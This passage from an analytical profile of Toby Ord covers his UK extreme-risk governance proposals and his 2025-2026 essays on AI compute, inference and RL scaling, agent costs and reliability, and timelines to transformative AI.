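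They also explained why governments would probably do too little. The whole world benefits when one country reduces an existential risk, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Regulation imposes visible costs on particular industries, while many of the people it protects have not yet been born.

By 2021 Ord had a detailed plan. His *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk Management* (2021) adapts a structure that banks and other companies use:

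- Government departments would house eight new units of two to six civil servants each. These would handle extreme risks day to day, in areas such as AI, biological security and the electricity grid.
- A Chief Risk Officer would oversee them, with the power to assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account.
- An independent institute with a staff of 13 would audit the work and advise the Chief Risk Officer.

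The whole system would cost £8.26 million a year, about half of it to make the first changes. Ord argued that Britain kept preparing for the last disaster. It added volcanic ash to its national risk assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions had disrupted Britain, although records from the 1700s already showed the danger. In its last public risk register before Covid, it estimated that a new infectious disease would likely cause up to 100 deaths.

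Ord supports the plan with his 1 in 6 estimate from *The Precipice*, but the case for it doesn't depend on that figure. Covid alone cost Britain over £300 billion in 2020, so the system would pay for itself if it made even a small difference to the next pandemic. It is harder to know whether it would, because a government can't check its risk managers against disasters that may come once a century, as a bank can against yearly losses. The costings also came from experts at Ord's institute and its counterpart in Cambridge, whose field stood to gain from the extra research money.

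### *Future Proof* and what followed

The plan reached a wider audience in June 2021 through *Future Proof*, a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) credited Ord with spearheading the report. He was one of its three lead authors, with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran the think tank. Eight other people contributed. Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung were responsible for the section on AI, and Sam Hilton for the one on risk management.

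Besides the three lines of defence, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) called for screening all synthetic DNA for dangerous pathogens and for a team to run exercises that test the government's plans. On AI, it proposed spending £600,000 a year on tracking progress, £1.5 million on bringing technical experts into government and £35 million on computing power for safety research and other socially useful work. It also recommended keeping AI out of the systems that command and control Britain's nuclear weapons, and changing the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons, which was so narrow that no system under development anywhere would meet it.

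A House of Lords committee was studying the same subject, and Ord sent it *Three lines of defence*, an earlier version of his plan with a Deputy National Security Adviser in place of the Chief Risk Officer. He told the committee that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. Ord was not among the 85 witnesses the committee heard in person.

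*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published by a House of Lords committee in December 2021, recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer. No document shows that Ord's ideas shaped this recommendation, although it resembles his own proposal. The passage leading up to it cites other witnesses, and the two posts differ. Ord's officer would manage risk from inside the government, and a separate institute would check the work. The Lords wanted their officer to lead an independent office that would do the checking. Ord's ideas could have reached the committee, since two of its members, Lord Browne and Lord Rees, had endorsed *Future Proof* in its opening pages.

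In July 2024 the Prime Minister created a single committee of ministers to oversee resilience, according to the UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update* (2025). The government presented this as part of its response to the public inquiry into Covid. The Lords had doubted that ministers could fix the problem, because spending on disasters that may never happen tends to lose out to more immediate needs.

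Other decisions came closer to what *Future Proof* proposed. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence promised that nuclear weapons would stay under human political control however it used AI, which is weaker than keeping AI out of the command systems. In 2023 the government founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and recruited technical experts to test advanced models. In 2024 it issued guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but left compliance voluntary. Many people besides Ord and his co-authors were asking for such measures, and by 2023 the success of ChatGPT had given governments their own reasons to pay attention to AI.

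### The United Nations and the OECD

Ord's clearest link with the UN is "Existential Risks to Humanity", a six-page essay in the *Human Development Report 2020*, the flagship publication of the UN Development Programme. The essay, on how humanity might destroy itself, fitted that year's theme of the pressure humans put on the planet. It was signed and gave Ord's own views, which the UN did not commit itself to by publishing it.

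In *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022) proposed that Britain encourage annual meetings of chief risk officers from around the world. They also suggested that Britain work out a light set of international rules on extreme risks with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand. These rules could lead to a treaty, with UN Security Council resolutions to give them legal force.

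In 2023 Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government published "Toward a Declaration on Future Generations", which Ord wrote with Thomas Hale, Fin Moorhouse and Anne-Marie Slaughter. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed such a declaration in 2021, and UN members adopted one in September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. The declaration commits them politically, but not legally, to take account of people not yet born, and they agreed to review progress in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

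Much less evidence supports the claim about the OECD. The OECD's biography of Ord, on its AI policy website, describes his research but mentions no advisory post.

### The atomic bomb and DeepMind

"Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb" (2022) is a report Ord wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, on whose board he now sits. He had used the same history in *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief written with Bostrom, MacAskill, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. It stressed how greatly and suddenly nuclear weapons had increased destructive power. The first atomic bomb was a thousand times as powerful as earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs were a thousand times as powerful again. Only six years passed between Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt and the destruction of Hiroshima.

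The comparison suggests that governments may have little time to prepare for a powerful new technology, but it is less useful as a guide to controlling one. In their 2014 chapter, Beckstead and Ord expected AI and engineered pathogens to be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, because small states or even private groups might eventually be able to cause a global disaster with these newer technologies.

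The best evidence of Ord's work with DeepMind is "Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games", a mathematical paper he lists among his works for 2018. He wrote it with Karl Tuyls, Shane Legg and several other researchers, most of them at DeepMind. The paper shows how to split a game in which the two players have different payoffs into two simpler games, each built from one player's payoffs alone.

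Two friends, Ann and Ben, want to spend an evening together. Ann gets 3 points if both go to the opera and 2 if both go to the cinema, Ben gets 2 and 3, and neither gets anything if they go to different places. The game has two obvious equilibria, in which they always meet at the opera or always meet at the cinema. In a third, both choose at random, with Ann picking the opera three times in five and Ben two times in five. If both players had Ann's payoffs, the random equilibrium would be for each to pick the opera two times in five, which is Ben's strategy in the original game. If both had Ben's payoffs, it would give Ann's strategy. The result also holds for larger games if both players mix over the same number of options, and the two smaller games are easier to analyse than the original.

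The paper shows that Ord did research with people at DeepMind, including Legg, one of its founders. It isn't about safety or policy, so it doesn't show what he advised the company about, or when.

Ord's list of policy reports ends in 2023, and his current biography lists no advisory post for 2025 or 2026. He has continued to write for AI policymakers, for example in a 2025 report on how the growing use of computing power to run AI models affects the governance of AI.

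## Research on AI at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2024 to 2026

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative studies the laws, institutions and norms that steer how people build and use AI. Its co-directors are Robert Trager, who specialises in international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. According to the initiative's *About* page, few other centres study AI governance from both the technical and the policy side. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4.25 million over four years for a technical programme there, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*.

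No public source gives the date when Ord joined. The earliest evidence is the *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a separate research organisation. The report gives his title as Senior Researcher at the Initiative and mentions the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, so Ord had the post within months of FHI's closure that April.

Ord's seat on GovAI's board is also connected to FHI, where Allan Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018. GovAI became independent of the university in 2021. Ord recalls that when he first met Dafoe, about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Ord sat on GovAI's advisory board, which became a formal board of directors in 2024. The board oversees GovAI, which had 30 full-time staff and spent $6.07 million that year, but GovAI's director makes most of the decisions. Ord was one of five directors on the board, according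 to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and also sat on the three-person board of its British subsidiary.

He has probably left GovAI's board since. In late November 2026 its *Team* page listed four directors, not including Ord. His biography at the Initiative still mentions the board seat, but GovAI is the better authority on its own board. Neither organisation has published a date or a reason.

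### Training a model and running it

Most of Ord's essays since 2025 concern how AI companies use their computing power, or compute. In pre-training, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards successful outputs on problems whose answers a computer can check. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions. The company pays for training once, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model.

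Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord holds that this growth then stalled, and that from late 2024 companies turned to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of working before they answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) examines the consequences if progress now comes from running models for longer. In *Writing*, the index of his essays, Ord says the shift may mean "the end of an era for AI governance".

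Companies might spend the extra inference on serving customers, which would make top performance expensive every time a model is used. Somebody who stole a model, or downloaded a publicly released one, would still have to pay for the computers to run it well. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would slow their spread. Rules based on training compute would also become less useful. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but a model below that threshold could outperform one above it by using more compute to produce each answer.

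The other possibility is that companies use the inference inside the lab, to train the next model. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that taught itself the board game Go, worked this way. Before each move it searched ahead, which produced a better move than it would have chosen without searching. Its developers then trained it to choose the better moves without the search, and repeated the process with the improved system. Ord thought the effects of doing this with language models were harder to predict, and might range from a revival of the old kind of scaling to AI that repeatedly improves itself. Regulators would also find this harder to follow, since the inference happens before there is any product to examine.

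### How much came from longer thinking

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord compared two Anthropic models to estimate how much of the recent progress came from inference. They were Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and an October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed Anthropic had built Sonnet 3.7 from. He used test scores from Epoch AI, a research group.

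Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them to show what it would have scored with only as many tokens as the older model used. Any advantage over the older model that remains is the direct benefit of RL, and the rest of the gain comes from thinking for longer.

| Test | Direct gain from RL | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
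|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longest chains of reasoning were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers, so they cost about 30 times as much.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had analysed the same models and suggested that each source contributed about half. They measured the direct benefit of RL by switching off the reasoning model's thinking. Ord points out that its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the benefit they credited to RL came from extra tokens. His correction seems right, but the data cover only two models from one company.

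Ord's split shows how much of the improvement customers have to pay for on every use, which is what matters for his argument about governance. It doesn't show that RL was unimportant. RL taught the newer model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, which the older model could not have done, so without RL Anthropic would have had neither gain.

### What more RL would cost

Later that month, Ord asked in *How Well Does RL Scale?* how much further companies could improve their models by adding RL. He began with two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising with RL compute in one chart and inference compute in the other. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the spacing of the marks shows that each axis covers about a 100-fold increase. Over that range, extra inference raised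 the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

Each tenfold increase in RL therefore improved performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference, but about 10,000 times as much RL. A later OpenAI chart fits this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL. Comparisons between successive models fit too. OpenAI's o3, trained with about ten times as much RL as o1, performed about as well as o1 did when given three times as many tokens.

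Part of the explanation is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning (RL). In pre-training it gets feedback on every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. In an earlier essay, Ord estimated that this reduces the information gained per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first, because companies had started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times as much RL raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind.

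He then estimated how much more compute RL would need to match one of the old steps between GPT models. According to two outside estimates, a 100-fold increase in training compute is equivalent to roughly a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL would need twice as many tenfold increases, which amounts to a million times as much compute. For Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size.

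The figure of one million is very sensitive to the assumed ratio between RL and inference scaling. If RL needed only one and a half times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference, the figure would be about 30,000. That would still be far too expensive, so the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio, though it assumes that companies will continue to do RL in much the same way.

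Ord's broader conclusion is harder to judge. He wrote that pre-training had stalled and that companies "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence." Thirteen months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It reported fast progress by public models in the abilities that matter for AI research. Such progress can come from longer thinking and better methods as well as from more training compute, so the report doesn't refute Ord, but it does show that capabilities kept rising quickly.

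### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR also produces the best-known measure of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The measure, called the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The horizon had grown exponentially for years, and forecasters extended this trend to predict when agents would be able to do a week's or a year's work. In December 2025 Ord asked whether the agents' costs were growing even faster.

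Ord divided the cost of a task at the agent's time horizon by the task's length in human hours, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a person's wage. He took the costs from a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows with the money spent on it. He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR keeps paying for tokens until an agent stops improving, and often well past that point. From the chart, he found each agent's lowest hourly rate and its rate near the limit of its ability.

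At their cheapest, the models cost from about $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Hourly costs were much higher on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the point where its progress began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

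Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to be estimates that might be several times too high, and that he had not plotted cost against release date. The last weakness matters most because his question was about change over time.

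The length of the lag would depend on how fast the cost of a given task falls once some agent can do it. If the cost fell tenfold a year, for example, a task that was ten times too expensive would become affordable in one year, and one that was a hundred times too expensive in two. At a steady rate, the lag would keep growing only if each new generation started further above an affordable price than the last.

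### How agents fail on long tasks

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so it matters how quickly the rate falls as tasks get longer. In 2025 Ord proposed that AI agents have something like the half-life of a radioactive atom, with the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. One would expect this pattern if a task has many steps and an error at any of them ruins the whole task.

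In February 2026 Ord gave up the proposal after reading an analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more flexible formula, which can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, T is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant when k is 1, which gives Ord's formula, and falls during the task when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the risk of failing in the next minute drops by about a quarter whenever the time spent on the task doubles.

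A formula with an extra setting always fits at least as well, so the better fit alone didn't persuade Ord. He changed his mind because every model differed from 1 in the same direction, by a statistically significant amount. With a time horizon of two hours, the values give:

| Value of k | Longest task with 80% success | Chance of success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ord's first proposal) | 39 minutes | 6% |
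| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 18 minutes | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | under 6 minutes | 31% |

Agents are therefore better at very long tasks than Ord had thought, and less reliable at short ones. The difference grows as the required success rate rises. The longest task that agents can complete 99% of the time is about 104 seconds if k = 1, but about 6 seconds if k = 0.6.

These extreme figures deserve little trust. METR's own formula fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord thought Hamilton's formula slightly more plausible in advance, but concluded that nobody knows the 99% figure. With the human value of k, Hamilton's formula gives the absurd result that a person with a two-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second.

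Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% one, so Ord expected its k to be closer to the human value. Hamilton instead estimated a k similar to the other agents', and Ord wrote that he was "pretty puzzled". Newer models may not resolve this soon, since Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### When AI might transform the world

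*Broad Timelines* (March 2026) concerns when AI will become transformative. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median estimate is 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years, and about a 20% chance that it will happen within five years.

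He argues that everyone should spread their estimates this widely, because well-informed people disagree and anyone who picks a narrow range must assume that most of the others are wrong. Many experts are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for predicting that powerful AI will come soon. He thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

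Ord warns ministers against choosing whichever plausible date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for certainty, because by then only crude responses will be left. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He thinks they should also plan less around today's politics, since by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and much more public anger about AI.

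The case for an early arrival became stronger in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

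The comparison period includes the first year of reasoning models and ends in the month when Ord wrote that cheap gains from RL were nearly over. Progress then sped up. Ord may still have been right about RL, because METR's estimate doesn't separate the gains by source, but his essay would have been wrong as a forecast of slower progress overall. The finding fits better with his February 2025 essay, which warned that AI labs' internal use of inference could feed back into AI development. The fit is loose because that essay was mainly about using inference to train models, while METR was measuring everything AI does to speed up research.

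Ajeya Cotra, who had served with Ord on GovAI's advisory board, works at METR but did not work on this assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she observed that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ord's own estimates leave less than a 10% chance for anything that soon. *Broad Timelines* uses a 2023 forecast by Cotra as an example of wide uncertainty.

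METR's result doesn't refute a median of 2038, because faster progress at one AI company falls far short of faster technological progress across the world. The evidence was also hard to interpret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it meant. This uncertainty supports Ord's case for wide estimates, but it is much weaker support for keeping the median at 2038, which he chose eight months before METR's assessment appeared.

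The date chosen for the arrival of transformative AI has practical consequences. Ord estimates that a new book needs about five years to have an effect, so it would retain 80% of its expected value if there were a one in five chance that transformative AI arrived first. If that chance were three in five, the book would retain 40%. It might still be worth writing, because Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their next best. Somebody who accepts the one-year extrapolation would expect the book to retain almost none of its value.
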